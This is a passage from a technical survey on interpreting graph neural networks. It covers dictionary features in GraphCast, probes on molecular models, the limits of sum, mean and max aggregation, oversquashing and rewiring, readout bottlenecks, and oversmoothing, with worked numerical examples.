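Scaling a single feature does not work for every quantity. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) studied MeshGraphNet, a GNN that simulates fluids, on the flow past a cylinder. Vortices break away from the cylinder at regular intervals, and the researchers tried to shift their timing by about a third of a cycle. Scaling individual dictionary entries more than doubled the squared error, and holding them constant made it almost six times as large. They succeeded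 by finding pairs of entries that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotating each pair together.

Rotation in the dictionary's coordinates removed 26.1% of the squared error, compared with 16.0% for principal components (the directions along which the states vary most) and 4.1% for the raw states. These figures may be optimistic because Hu and colleagues chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final scores. They also edited the states after the last message-passing layer, where a decoder turns each node's state into a velocity separately, so the experiment tests only how the decoder uses the features, not how message passing does.

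### Features that follow the mesh

Some entries in the GraphCast dictionary follow the pattern of the mesh regardless of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call them grid-locked features and attribute them to how the mesh is built. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Each of six rounds of refinement then splits every triangle into four, and the mesh keeps the edges from every round so that information can travel far in one step.

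The nodes therefore have very different surroundings. Three quarters of them appear only in the last round and have six neighbours. Each of the 12 original corners has five neighbours at each of the seven levels, 35 in all, the farthest about 7,000 kilometres away. Since a layer sums its messages, a corner adds up 35 of them, while most nodes add up six. Their states can differ even under identical weather, and an autoencoder trained on all nodes together has to use some dictionary entries to represent that difference.

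GraphCast is unusual among GNNs because its graph is the same for every input, so each node always represents the same place on Earth. Averaging a feature's activation at each node over time therefore produces a map, and these maps make the grid-locked features visible.

Because the graph is fixed, a node's location, climate and number of neighbours never vary independently, so when an entry is active in one region, the activations alone cannot show which of the three it responds to. Running the trained network on a mesh rotated relative to the Earth could help separate them, because features of the weather should stay in place while features of the mesh move with it. The obstacle is architectural, in the sense used in the first section. A mesh with only the finest edges would give almost every node six neighbours, but it would lose the long-range links.

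Conventions in the data can mislead a probe in the same way. Some of UMA-S's internal numbers change when a crystal is rotated. Stepurko and Laulainen used a probe on all the internal numbers to classify crystals by symmetry type, with an F1 of 0.897. The score fell to 0.408 when they rotated the test crystals at random, because the probe had relied on the orientation in which the database stores its crystals. The F1 of a probe restricted to numbers that rotation doesn't change fell by only about 0.02.

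### Probes on molecules

Dictionaries are still rare for molecular networks, and researchers often pool the atom vectors before training one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), for example, trains a sparse autoencoder on one vector per molecule, so the dictionary entries cannot show which atom carries a feature.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) also used pooled states, applying linear probes to ten molecular models. Many properties of a molecule can be guessed from its list of atoms, so Steier first removed everything a linear map could predict from that list. What remained depended heavily on the training task. In PaiNN, one of the GNNs, a probe for an electronic energy gap reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 when the network had been trained on that gap, and 0.31 when the same architecture had been trained on total energy.

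More flexible probes gave false results in this test. After the removal, decision-tree probes still predicted average atomic mass with an $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.95, although the mass depends only on the list of atoms. They reconstructed the information from nonlinear traces in the states. Steier therefore recommends linear probes after removing information from the states with a linear method.

### From node states to messages

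A cyclone is a pattern that spans many places, with low pressure at the centre and winds circling it. By layer 8, a node can have gathered this pattern from its surroundings, and entry 3243 marks the result. The entry doesn't show which neighbours supplied the information or how the MLPs combined it. Similarly, a dictionary trained on a shortest-path network might contain a direction for the current distance, but it would not show that the network adds edge lengths and takes a minimum.

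Liu and colleagues took the best cyclone entry at each layer and compared its activation with the storm's position at the time of the input and six hours later. The entries matched the earlier position at least as well as the later one up to layer 7, and matched the later one better from layer 8 on. Somewhere in the middle, then, the states begin to describe the forecast more than the input. But each layer had its own dictionaries, and the comparison doesn't show which entries in one layer produced a given entry in the next.

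In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) follow the change without a dictionary. For each layer they train one linear map with an offset, shared by all nodes, to translate the node states into the final layer's coordinates. GraphCast's own decoder then turns the translated states into a weather map. The forecasts improve from layer to layer, with large-scale patterns changing first and finer detail later. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) apply the same kind of translation, then compare single coordinates of the node states across layers. In the three coordinates they plotted for one forecast, layer 4 already had almost the same broad pattern as layer 16. They computed principal components only at the final layer. The first component, fitted to one tropical region,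 closely resembled a map of humidity.

All of these studies of GraphCast leave out the edge states. The mesh has 327,660 directed edges, so the edge states contain eight times as many numbers as the node states, and MacMillan and Ouellette cite storage as one reason for omitting them. Beylich and colleagues can ignore them because the decoder reads only the nodes. But explaining how messages produce a feature requires the edge states, since they are an input to every message. Dictionaries for such states are possible. *PairSAE* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on the pair representations of protein-structure models, which hold a vector for each pair of positions. For GraphCast, one would still have to connect the dictionary entries on edges to those on nodes, for instance by changing an entry at one node's neighbours and measuring which entries change at that node one layer later.

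## Aggregation: what is lost and what survives only across several nodes

To follow a feature from a node's neighbours to the node itself, an investigator has to trace it through the aggregation. Different collections of messages can produce the same vector, and whatever the node computes from that vector can't depend on which collection produced it. The investigator can still examine the neighbours' states.

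### Sum, mean, maximum and minimum

Four small collections of one-number messages show how the aggregations differ.

| Messages | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| {2, 2} | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 1} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The collections {1, 3} and {2, 2} have the same sum and mean but different maximums and minimums. Of these four aggregations, only the sum separates {1} from {1, 1}. The sum is the same for {4} and {2, 2}, but the mean is different. *Breaking the Expressive Bottlenecks of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls these aggregations incomparable, since each separates some collections that another doesn't. A GAT also gives {1} and {1, 1} the same result, because the attention weights around a node add up to 1.

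Multiplying the messages by a matrix first doesn't help a sum or a mean distinguish collections it would otherwise confuse, and adding a ReLU may not help either. Xu and colleagues use the collections {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3}, which both add up to 5. With any matrix and no bias, each output coordinate after the ReLU is either zero for all these messages or proportional to them, so the two sums still agree. Adding a bias can separate them. ReLU$(x - 1)$ turns the first collection into five zeros and the second into 1 and 2, so the sums become 0 and 3.

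The mean and the maximum have limits that no such encoding removes. Xu and colleagues prove that the mean keeps at most the proportions of the different messages, and the maximum at most which ones occur. How much accuracy this loses depends on the data. On two sets of Reddit discussion threads where every node had the same input, networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0% with two classes and 20.0% with five, the same as guessing. Networks with sum aggregation scored 92.4% and 57.5%. Giving the mean networks each node's number of neighbours as an input raised their scores to 71.2% and 41.3%. On a set of film collaboration graphs whose inputs already included that number, the mean was only 1.4 points behind the sum, and on a small set of chemical compounds it was 2 points ahead.

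### When a sum loses nothing

Xu and colleagues also prove that a sum can preserve the full collection of messages, including repeats, if the network encodes them first. The messages must come from a countable set, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the number arriving at once must be limited. Their encoding turns message number $z$ into $N^{-z}$, where $N$ is larger than the number of messages arriving. With at most nine messages, $N$ can be 10. The messages 1, 2 and 3 then become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so {1, 3} gives 0.101 and {2, 2} gives 0.02. Each decimal place counts the copies of one message, and no count exceeds 9.

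This encoding needs only one number per node, but with 100 kinds of message that number needs 100 decimal places. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 digits. Giving each kind its own coordinate instead takes 100 coordinates, each holding a small count. Both methods use far more bits than necessary. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to choose up to nine messages from 100 kinds, so 42 bits would be enough to label them all.

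Navuluru and colleagues point out that the node must also combine the sum with its own state without losing information. GIN does this by weighting the node's own encoded state by $1 + \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is irrational and the encoded messages are rational, no change in the neighbours' sum can cancel a change in the node's own state.

Messages made of real numbers need more coordinates. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (Amir, Gortler and colleagues, 2023) considers up to $n$ messages of $d$ real numbers each. A lossless sum needs at least $nd$ coordinates, and $2nd + 1$ are enough for almost any choice of weights if the encoder uses a smooth activation such as tanh. For ten neighbours with 32 numbers each, the sum needs at least 320 coordinates, and 641 are enough.

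A ReLU encoder of any finite size gives some different multisets of messages the same sum. The encoder is linear on each of finitely many regions, so if 0.99, 1 and 1.01 lie in one region, {0.99, 1.01} and {1, 1} have the same encoded sum. A smooth encoder can give these multisets different sums, but the difference is small. Moving two equal messages apart by $\epsilon$ in each direction changes the sum by roughly $\epsilon^2$ times the encoder's curvature, so a shift of 0.01 changes it by something like 0.0001. Amir and colleagues prove that every smooth encoder has this kind of instability. A probe that works with noisy or rounded states can therefore fail to distinguish two multisets even when the sum is lossless in theory.

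On real graphs, ReLU does better than the theorem might suggest. Amir and colleagues tested whether networks matched colour refinement on 600 graphs. With one number per node, the ReLU network failed on 17 graphs and the networks with smooth activations failed on none. With 100 numbers per node, the ReLU network also had no failures.

The problem is harder for a fixed network that has to work on graphs of every size, because the number of messages has no limit. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, cite a proof by Khalife and Basu that no ReLU network with a fixed number of layers can match even two rounds of colour refinement on all graphs. Kojelis and Lutz show that, if Schanuel's conjecture holds, sigmoid or tanh networks can match any fixed number of rounds with one number per node and integer weights. The conjecture,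 which is still open, concerns when exponentials of numbers are algebraically independent. The result depends on it because the network has to distinguish exponentials of different sums.

All of this assumes exact real numbers, but computers round to limited precision. *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2024) proves that a floating-point sum, taken in increasing order, counts repeated messages only up to a fixed bound. With two significant digits, a sum of ones stops at 100, because 101 rounds back to 100. A node with 100 neighbours that each send a 1 therefore gets the same sum as a node with 1,000. In the usual 32-bit format the sum stops at 16,777,216, which is too high to matter on most graphs, but in a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits it stops at 2,048.

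Rounding also makes sums depend on order. In two-digit arithmetic, $(1 + (-1)) + 0.01$ is 0.01, while $(1 + 0.01) + (-1)$ is 0. If the software adds messages in the order of node numbers, two automorphic nodes can end up with slightly different states. An investigator who finds a tiny difference between such nodes should suspect rounding before anything the network learned.

### What the receiver discards and the interpreter can recover

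In round 2 of the Bellman-Ford example, node $b$ takes the minimum of 4 from $s$ and 3 from $a$. It keeps the 3 but not the fact that $a$ supplied it. If $s$ had supplied the 3 instead, $b$ would hold the same number.

An interpreter can trace the 3 to its supplier through the states after round 1, as with the 5 at $c$ earlier. If the edge $s$–$b$ had length 3, both neighbours would match, but the algorithm would have no unique supplier either. The losing candidate remains available to the network, because $b$ compares the direct edge again in every round.

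In wider networks, a maximum or minimum acts on each coordinate separately, so different neighbours can supply different parts of one vector. An interpreter can list which neighbour supplied each coordinate, but the list omits the next-best values, which would be used if those neighbours were removed. For example, if the edge $a$–$b$ were deleted, $b$ would still have a distance, because it would use the 4 from $s$. Although a sum mixes all the messages, it is the easiest aggregation to split up again if the individual messages are available. Each neighbour contributes an exact share, and subtracting that share gives the sum without that neighbour.

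Tracing a value to its senders doesn't show what information the receiver can use. If {1, 3} and {2, 2} are both summed to 4, a probe that distinguishes them at the senders detects information that didn't reach the receiver.

### A property that no single node contains

In a path of ten nodes, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each node is marked. The task is to find the parity of the marked nodes, meaning whether their number is even or odd. This requires all ten results, because given any nine, the tenth is equally likely to make the number even or odd.

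After two message-passing layers, each node's state depends only on nodes at most two edges away, and so on no more than five marks. A probe for the parity on any single node will be right half the time, however powerful it is. An investigator who probed all ten nodes one at a time might conclude that the network had lost the parity. But node 3 can hold the number of marks on nodes 1 to 5, and node 8 the number on nodes 6 to 10, and those two numbers together determine the parity.

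A failed probe on one node is therefore evidence about that node only. Probing several nodes together avoids this limit, but again raises the problem that the probe may compute the answer itself. A linear probe can't read the parity from the two counts, because parity flips with each additional mark. A nonlinear probe can, but only by performing the last step of the computation, so its success shows that the two states determine the parity but doesn't show that the network computed it.

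If the readout computes the parity from all ten states, changing the mark on any one node always changes the answer, even though no probe on a single node can beat guessing. A large effect from patching one node therefore doesn't mean that the answer is stored there.

The 50% figure also depends on marking each node by a fair coin flip. If each node has a 1% chance of a mark, the number of marks is even 91% of the time, so a probe that always predicts "even" scores 91% without learning anything.

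### Large receptive fields and states of fixed width

With nine layers, every node on the path can depend on all ten marks, so a single state could hold their parity. Each added layer enlarges the receptive field, the set of nodes that can influence a state, but the state's width stays the same. Alon and Yahav introduced the term oversquashing for the resulting loss of information.

How fast the receptive field grows depends on the graph. Within ten steps, a node reaches 21 nodes on a long path, 221 on a large square grid and 3,070 on a tree where every node has three neighbours. Of these three graphs, the field grows exponentially only on the tree.

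Suppose every node of that tree carries one random bit. Message passing ignores the order of neighbours, which removes about half of the information, but at least 1,534 bits remain. A state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each can hold only 1,024 bits, so no choice of weights can make it preserve everything that distinguishes the inputs, though a wider state could.

Most tasks don't require a node to keep all the information it receives. Bellman-Ford condenses the whole graph into one number per node and still computes every distance correctly. Parity on a path needs only a few bits per node, even though it depends on every mark. Each node can track the parity of the marks at distance 1, then at distance 2 and so on. To get the next parity, it adds its neighbours' latest values and removes the marks whose path to the neighbour runs through the node itself, so it stores only its last two values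 and a running total. Oversquashing becomes a problem when a node must keep many distant details separate.

### Measuring influence

The usual measure of how much node $u$ affects node $v$ is the size of a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another:

$$I(v, u) = \left\| \frac{\partial h_v^{(L)}}{\partial h_u^{(0)}} \right\|$$

It gives the change in $v$'s state after $L$ layers per small change in $u$'s input. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, quote an upper bound by Di Giovanni and colleagues:

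$$I(v, u) \le (c_\sigma\, w\, p)^L\, (\tilde{A}^L)_{vu}$$

Here $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, $w$ the largest weight and $p$ the width of the states. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ holds the weight each node gives each neighbour, so $(\tilde{A}^L)_{vu}$ adds up the weights of all walks of $L$ steps between $u$ and $v$. The first factor comes from the model and the second from the graph. The bound can prove that the influence is small, but not that it is large.

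On the tree with three neighbours per node, exactly one ten-step walk links two nodes that are ten steps apart. If a network only averages over neighbours, the influence of one node on the other is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about 0.000017. If it sums instead, the influence is 1, but the sum also includes contributions from the other 59,048 ten-step walks, so the distant node's share is the same. Raw Jacobian values from different networks are therefore hard to compare.

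Bellman-Ford shows another weakness of the measure. A small increase in the starting value of $s$ raises the final distance of $c$ by the same amount, however far apart they are. The derivative with respect to the length of the edge $s$–$b$ is 0 because the shortest path to $b$ doesn't use that edge, but shortening the edge from 4 to 2 would change the distances of both $b$ and $c$. The Jacobian describes small changes around one input, so with a minimum or maximum it can miss connections that matter for other inputs.

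### Narrow passages and the volume of messages

*Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) separates two problems that have both come to be called oversquashing. One is a topological bottleneck, which is a narrow passage in the graph, and the other is a computational bottleneck, where a large volume of messages converges on one node. The paper measures the computational bottleneck by counting the walks of up to $L$ steps from that node.

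The Cheeger constant is one measure of how narrow a graph's bottleneck is. Each way of splitting the graph in two has a ratio, which is the number of edges crossing the split divided by the smaller of the two sides' total neighbour counts. The constant is the lowest of these ratios. If a single edge joins two groups of ten nodes, and every node is connected to all the others in its group, the constant is 1/91, or about 0.011. If all 20 nodes are connected to each other, it is about 0.53.

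A graph made up of a hub joined to 100 neighbours, with no other edges, has a constant of 1, the highest possible, so it has no narrow passage. But the hub has to fit 100 messages into one state after a single layer, so the volume of messages can cause trouble even between adjacent nodes. A graph can also have a narrow passage but few messages in total, as when a long chain joins two small groups.

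Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica's main example of volume without narrowness is a grid. On a ten-by-ten grid, the influence between nodes in a GCN fell as they added layers, and wider states delayed the fall. The grid is a less clean example than the hub, because a straight cut through the middle crosses only 10 edges, with a neighbour count of 180 on each side. The constant is therefore at most 0.056, and it shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. Their count of walks also overstates how much a state has to hold, because extra walks to the same node bring no new input. On a large grid, about 1.4 million walks of up to ten steps lead to only 221 different nodes.

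Separating the two problems still matters in practice because fixing one can worsen the other. Rewiring widens bottlenecks by adding edges, but every new edge adds messages. Filtering reduces the number of messages but may cut the only link between two regions.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also discuss a different division by Blayney and colleagues, who trace the harm either to states with too little capacity or to states that respond too weakly to distant inputs. This division is more useful for someone reading the network. No probe can find information that is missing because the state ran out of capacity, but if the response is only weak, the information may remain as a small variation that a sensitive probe could detect, even though the network makes little use of it.

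### How much rewiring helps

Kormann and colleagues doubt that oversquashing matters much in practice. They tested three rewiring methods on 11 datasets, using networks of 2 to 64 layers and tuning the settings separately for each depth. The table gives each dataset's best score at any depth without rewiring and its best score with any of the three methods. The scores without rewiring come from a GCN for the first seven datasets and a GIN for the last four.

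| Dataset | Without rewiring | With rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 77.7 |
| CiteSeer | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| PubMed | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Roman-Empire | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| OGBN-arXiv | 55.7 | 57.6 |
| Photo | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| Computers | 77.7 | 81.3 |
| Mutag | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| Enzymes | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| Proteins | 66.5 | 72.9 |
| Peptides-func | 60.7 | 59.7 |

Most of the gains from rewiring are small, even though picking the best of three methods favours it. The clearest exception is Proteins, where one method gained 6.4 points. All three methods lowered the score on Peptides-func, which comes from a benchmark meant to require long-range information. Kormann and colleagues also compared accuracy with two measures of edge curvature, which are low where an edge bridges poorly connected regions. No dataset showed a significant rise in accuracy with both measures.

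Their explanation is that the labels in these datasets mostly depend on nearby nodes, and that a network can process the parts of a receptive field separately. This is plausible for citation networks and shopping data. But the experiments test remedies for narrow passages, and those remedies add messages, so the experiments provide little evidence about the volume of messages. A remedy could also fail even if the problem exists, because rewiring changes a graph whose original edges may have been informative.

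Kormann and colleagues describe work by Alon and Yahav that provides some of the evidence for taking oversquashing seriously. Alon and Yahav built an artificial task whose answer depends on distant nodes, and common GNNs failed as the distance grew. They also improved an eight-layer GNN on a real dataset by connecting all nodes to each other, so that information no longer had to pass along many edges.

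Learned algorithms fall between these positions. Finding a shortest route with 100 edges takes 100 rounds of ordinary message passing, so information from nearby nodes isn't enough. But Bellman-Ford needs only one number per node to carry the result. A network that fails on long routes may have learned a poor way to compress its messages, or it may have too few layers, and we can't tell which from a low Jacobian alone.

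### What the readout discards

The readout also aggregates when it pools node states, and a sum or mean can discard what the layers computed. Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026) prove in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* that, for graphs of a given size, any linear readout that ignores node order depends only on the average of the final node states. Replacing every final state with that average would leave the output unchanged.

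Adding a vector to one node's final state and subtracting it from another's leaves the answer exactly the same, so the answer does not depend on any feature that appears only as a difference between nodes' final states, however well a probe decodes it. The same change one layer earlier can affect the answer, because the last layer's nonlinearity may respond differently at the two nodes.

The readout also determines whether parity survives. If each node's final state holds its own mark, summing the states gives the number of marks, and a small network applied to the sum can compute whether that number is even. Averaging the states can lose parity, because one mark on two nodes and two marks on four nodes both give 0.5.

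The message-passing layers determine which states are pooled, so they affect how much information pooling loses. Talhi and colleagues describe this bottleneck as independent of how powerful those layers are, but that holds only for a given set of states. By Xu and colleagues' result, the sum preserves the whole collection of states if the last layer encodes them suitably. Pooling alone can't recover how the states were arranged on the graph. On a path of four nodes, the states 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 pool to the same result, although the two ones are neighbours only in the first. If the answer depends on whether they are neighbours, earlier layers have to encode that in the states.

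The readout that Talhi and colleagues propose also uses the graph. It finds all the graph's automorphisms, groups the pairs of nodes that these map to one another, and builds a matrix with one random number per group. The eigenvectors of this matrix divide the states into blocks, one of which holds the average. The readout then lists the size of each block in a fixed order. With the message-passing layers untrained and unchanged, it separated 33 of 36 pairs of graphs that colour refinement can't tell apart, while ordinary pooling made the two graphs in each pair look almost identical. In a trained test on two highly symmetric graphs of 16 nodes, accuracy rose from about 45% to 100%.

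The readout distinguishes the ring of six nodes from the two triangles by their symmetries, which it computes from the graph itself. With identical inputs, every node in both graphs has the same state, so only the block for the average is non-zero, and it is the same in both. But the ring has four blocks, with the average last, while the triangles have three, with the average second or third. Talhi and colleagues take such results as evidence that ordinary pooling hides information already present in the states, but that can't be the explanation for these two graphs. An investigator who saw only the improved accuracy might look for the difference in the node states, where there is none.

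The results on ordinary molecules were mixed. On ZINC, where the task is to predict a numerical property of molecules, using the new readout alone raised the average error from 0.38 to 0.61. On MolHIV, where the task is to identify molecules that inhibit HIV, combining it with a sum raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.79. Finding all the automorphisms also takes a lot of computation on large or highly symmetric graphs.

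## Repeated mixing: how oversmoothing makes node states alike

A single aggregation can give two nodes with different neighbourhoods the same result. Repeated aggregation can cause oversmoothing, in which the states of all nodes approach one another, or a fixed pattern set by node degree (the number of neighbours), as layers are added. An investigator examining a deep layer may then find almost the same vector at every node. Whether the input can still be recovered from those vectors depends on what made them alike.

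### Averaging on a three-node path

In the path graph 1–2–3, each node has one number. Node 1 starts at 1, and nodes 2 and 3 start at 0. In each layer, every node's number is replaced by the mean of that number and its neighbours' numbers.

| Layers | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 1 minus node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
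| 3 | 0.347 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

Each layer multiplies the three numbers by the matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern over the nodes that a layer only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. $P$ has the eigenvectors $(1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(3, -4, 3)$, with eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6. Writing the starting values as a combination of these patterns gives the states after $k$ layers:

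$$\tfrac{2}{7}\,(1, 1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k (1, 0, -1) + \tfrac{1}{14}\left(-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^k (3, -4, 3)$$

The first term is a weighted average of the starting values, with weights of 2/7 for each end and 3/7 for the middle, and it never changes. The second term is the difference between the ends, which halves at every layer. The third is the difference between the middle and the ends, which shrinks by a factor of six at every layer.

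On any connected graph with self-loops (each node counts as its own neighbour), one eigenvalue is 1 and all the others are smaller in size, so the same thing happens at a speed set by the largest of these. Without self-loops, the states on the path would go from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0), then (0.5, 0, 0.5), then back to (0, 0.5, 0), and never settle.

### Destroyed, shrunk or hard to decode

After ten layers, the states at the two ends of the path differ by only 0.001. But $P$ is invertible, so exact arithmetic can still recover the starting values from the node states at any finite depth.

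After three layers, the difference between the two ends has shrunk to an eighth of its original size, but a linear probe on both ends can still recover it by learning to multiply by 8.

The starting value of a single node is harder to decode. After three layers, node 1's starting value is

$$-42\,h_1 + 93\,h_2 - 50\,h_3$$

These large weights nearly cancel, so they magnify small errors. The formula gives 1.017 instead of 1 when the states are rounded to three decimals, and 1.27 when they are rounded to two. After six layers, undoing the averaging from states rounded to three decimals gives (0.80, 0.29, −0.23) instead of (1, 0, 0). The difference between the ends is still about right, at 1.02, but rounding has removed the contrast between the middle and the ends. In the usual 32-bit format, that contrast drops below the spacing between neighbouring numbers after 10 layers, and the difference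 between the ends does so after 26.

A probe that reads only one node does worse because it can't combine states. If the three starting values are independent and have equal variance, a linear probe on node 1's state explains 50% of the variance in node 1's starting value after one layer, 34% after three and 24% in the limit of many layers.

A network destroys information when two different inputs lead to identical states, since no decoder can then tell them apart. This happens if node 3 is removed from the path. The two remaining nodes both take the mean of the same two numbers, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (0.5, 0.5) after one layer. A small change in the averaging rule can also destroy information on the three-node path. If each node gives half the weight to its own number and half to the mean of its neighbours, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2 and 0, and one layer turns (1, −1, 1) into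 zeros.

Ed-dib and Aboussalah (2026), in *Aggregation Dispersion*, use this second rule to study how far a graph has mixed its nodes. They prove that mixing is complete after $k$ layers, with every node holding the same weighted average, exactly when the matrix $P^k$ has rank one. If $P$ is invertible and the graph has more than one node, mixing is never complete at finite depth. They also note that a nonlinearity can make the states identical before the graph has mixed them. For instance, a ReLU sets every state to zero if all its inputs are negative. A weight matrix that is not invertible also destroys information, as when a layer replaces two coordinates with their sum or has fewer coordinates than the layer before.

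Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Deconvolutional Networks on Graph Data*, tried to reconstruct a GCN's input from its smoothed states. If the activation function is invertible, like tanh, and there is no noise, one can undo the activation and divide each pattern by its eigenvalue, provided no eigenvalue is zero. If the states are noisy, they prove that inversion increases the variance of the noise for common activation functions. In a test on traffic data from 4,438 road sensors, a decoder based on an approximate inverse had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for a GCN decoder. Adding a learned step to remove noise reduced the error to 0.07, so noise was a bigger obstacle in practice than the lack of an inverse formula.

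### Two limits and what the proofs assume

Kipf and Welling had already seen GCN accuracy peak at two layers. With more layers, it fell on the training data as well as the test data, so they doubted that overfitting was the main cause, according to *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026). Li, Han and Wu introduced the term oversmoothing in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018). They showed that a GCN's aggregation is a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that moves each value towards its neighbours' average.

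They also credited smoothing with the GCN's success. On the Cora citation network, with 20 labelled documents per class, a one-layer GCN was 70.8% accurate, compared with 53.1% for the same network without aggregation. With two layers, the accuracies were 79.8% and 55.9%. They then ran untrained GCNs on a social network of 34 karate club members in two groups. Two layers separated the groups fairly well, but with three or more the groups mixed.

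Their theorem covers aggregation alone, without weights or nonlinearities, on graphs where no connected part is bipartite. (A bipartite graph has two sets of nodes with edges only between the sets, like the path without self-loops.) Within each connected part, the states converge to one of two limits:

- With mean aggregation, every node gets the same value.
- With the GCN's aggregation, each node's value is proportional to $\sqrt{d_v}$, where $d_v$ again counts the node itself as well as its neighbours.

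The printed theorem has $1/\sqrt{d_v}$ in the second case, but the text correctly gives $\sqrt{d_v}$. On the path, repeatedly applying the GCN's rule takes (1, 0, 0) towards (0.286, 0.350, 0.286), so the middle node remains distinguishable from the end nodes. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the confusion in later work to researchers who knew only the uniform limit and applied it to GCNs.

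Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, added weights and ReLU. Let $d_{\mathcal{M}}(H)$ be the distance from the node states $H$ to the nearest set of states with the degree-scaled form. They prove that each GCN layer satisfies

$$d_{\mathcal{M}}(H^{(\ell+1)}) \le s\lambda\, d_{\mathcal{M}}(H^{(\ell)})$$

Here $s$ is the weight matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch a vector, and $\lambda$ is the largest absolute value among the aggregation's eigenvalues other than 1. ReLU cannot increase the distance because the limiting pattern has no negative entries. If $s\lambda < 1$ at every layer, the distance shrinks exponentially, and in the limit two nodes' states can differ only if the nodes differ in degree or belong to different connected components.

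On the path, $\lambda$ is 1/2, so the theorem guarantees convergence for any $s$ below 2. In large, dense random graphs, $\lambda$ is close to zero, so the guarantee extends to much larger weights. But when $s$ is below 1, all the states go to zero, which satisfies the theorem trivially. When $s\lambda$ exceeds 1, the bound allows the distance to grow, which some later researchers took to mean that nodes could become too different.

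*Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing* (Roth, 2024) shows why that reading is wrong for linear networks. Suppose each layer on the path also multiplies everything by 3. The difference between the ends then grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer and reaches about 58 after ten. But the common value grows by a factor of 3 per layer and reaches about 17,000, so the difference still halves at every layer relative to the states. The weights don't affect this ratio because they rescale all patterns over the nodes equally. The smoothing follows from power iteration, the standard result that repeated multiplication by a matrix brings out the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

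The limiting pattern need not be smooth. On this path, under the summing layer from the section on node order, the ratio of the middle node's state to an end node's is 1.5 after one layer and 1.4 after two, and approaches $\sqrt{2}$. Roth treats this as the general case, in which every coordinate converges to the same pattern over the nodes, and reserves the word oversmoothing for the uniform and degree-scaled patterns. Roth's proof uses the same weights at every layer. Zhang, Deidda and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, prove the same result for linear networks with independent random weights at each layer. For nonlinear networks, their proofs cover only cases where the states stay positive. None of these theorems describes how training changes the weights, so whether trained networks oversmooth is an empirical question.

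### Why some smoothing helps

Li, Han and Wu's two-layer results suggested that a little smoothing is useful, and *Not too little, not too much* (Keriven, 2022) proves this for two simple models. Each node has hidden variables that its features only partly reveal. Nodes with close hidden variables share a strong edge, so averaging over neighbours can restore some of the missing information. The network averages $k$ times and then fits a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

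In one example of the regression model, the hidden variables have variance 2 along one direction and 0.5 along a second. The label depends only on the first direction, but the single observed feature mixes both, so the second acts as noise. One round of averaging cuts the variances to 0.89 and 0.06, which raises the ratio of signal variance to noise variance from 4 to 16. If the penalty is negligible, Keriven's formula implies that the unexplained share of the label's variance falls from 20% to 6%.

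By the same formula, the error would keep falling as $k$ grows if there were no penalty. With the penalty, the error rises again at larger $k$ because the signal becomes so small that the penalty prevents the regression from amplifying it. In this model, then, too much smoothing hurts because it shrinks the signal, even though it shrinks the noise faster.

In the classification model, each node belongs to one of two communities. One round moves each node about halfway to the centre of its own community, which cuts the variance within a community to a quarter. If the centres are far apart, they barely move at first, so the communities become easier to separate before they merge.

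Smoothing can also increase the error with every round. This happens when the label depends on the direction with less variance, because the signal then shrinks faster than the noise. Keriven proves the benefit of the first round but only approximates the later ones, and the number of nodes the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables. Even so, smoothing matters for probing because a node's class may become easier to decode over the first few layers while its own input features become harder to decode. Neither trend alone shows how much information the network has lost.

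### Measuring how alike the states are

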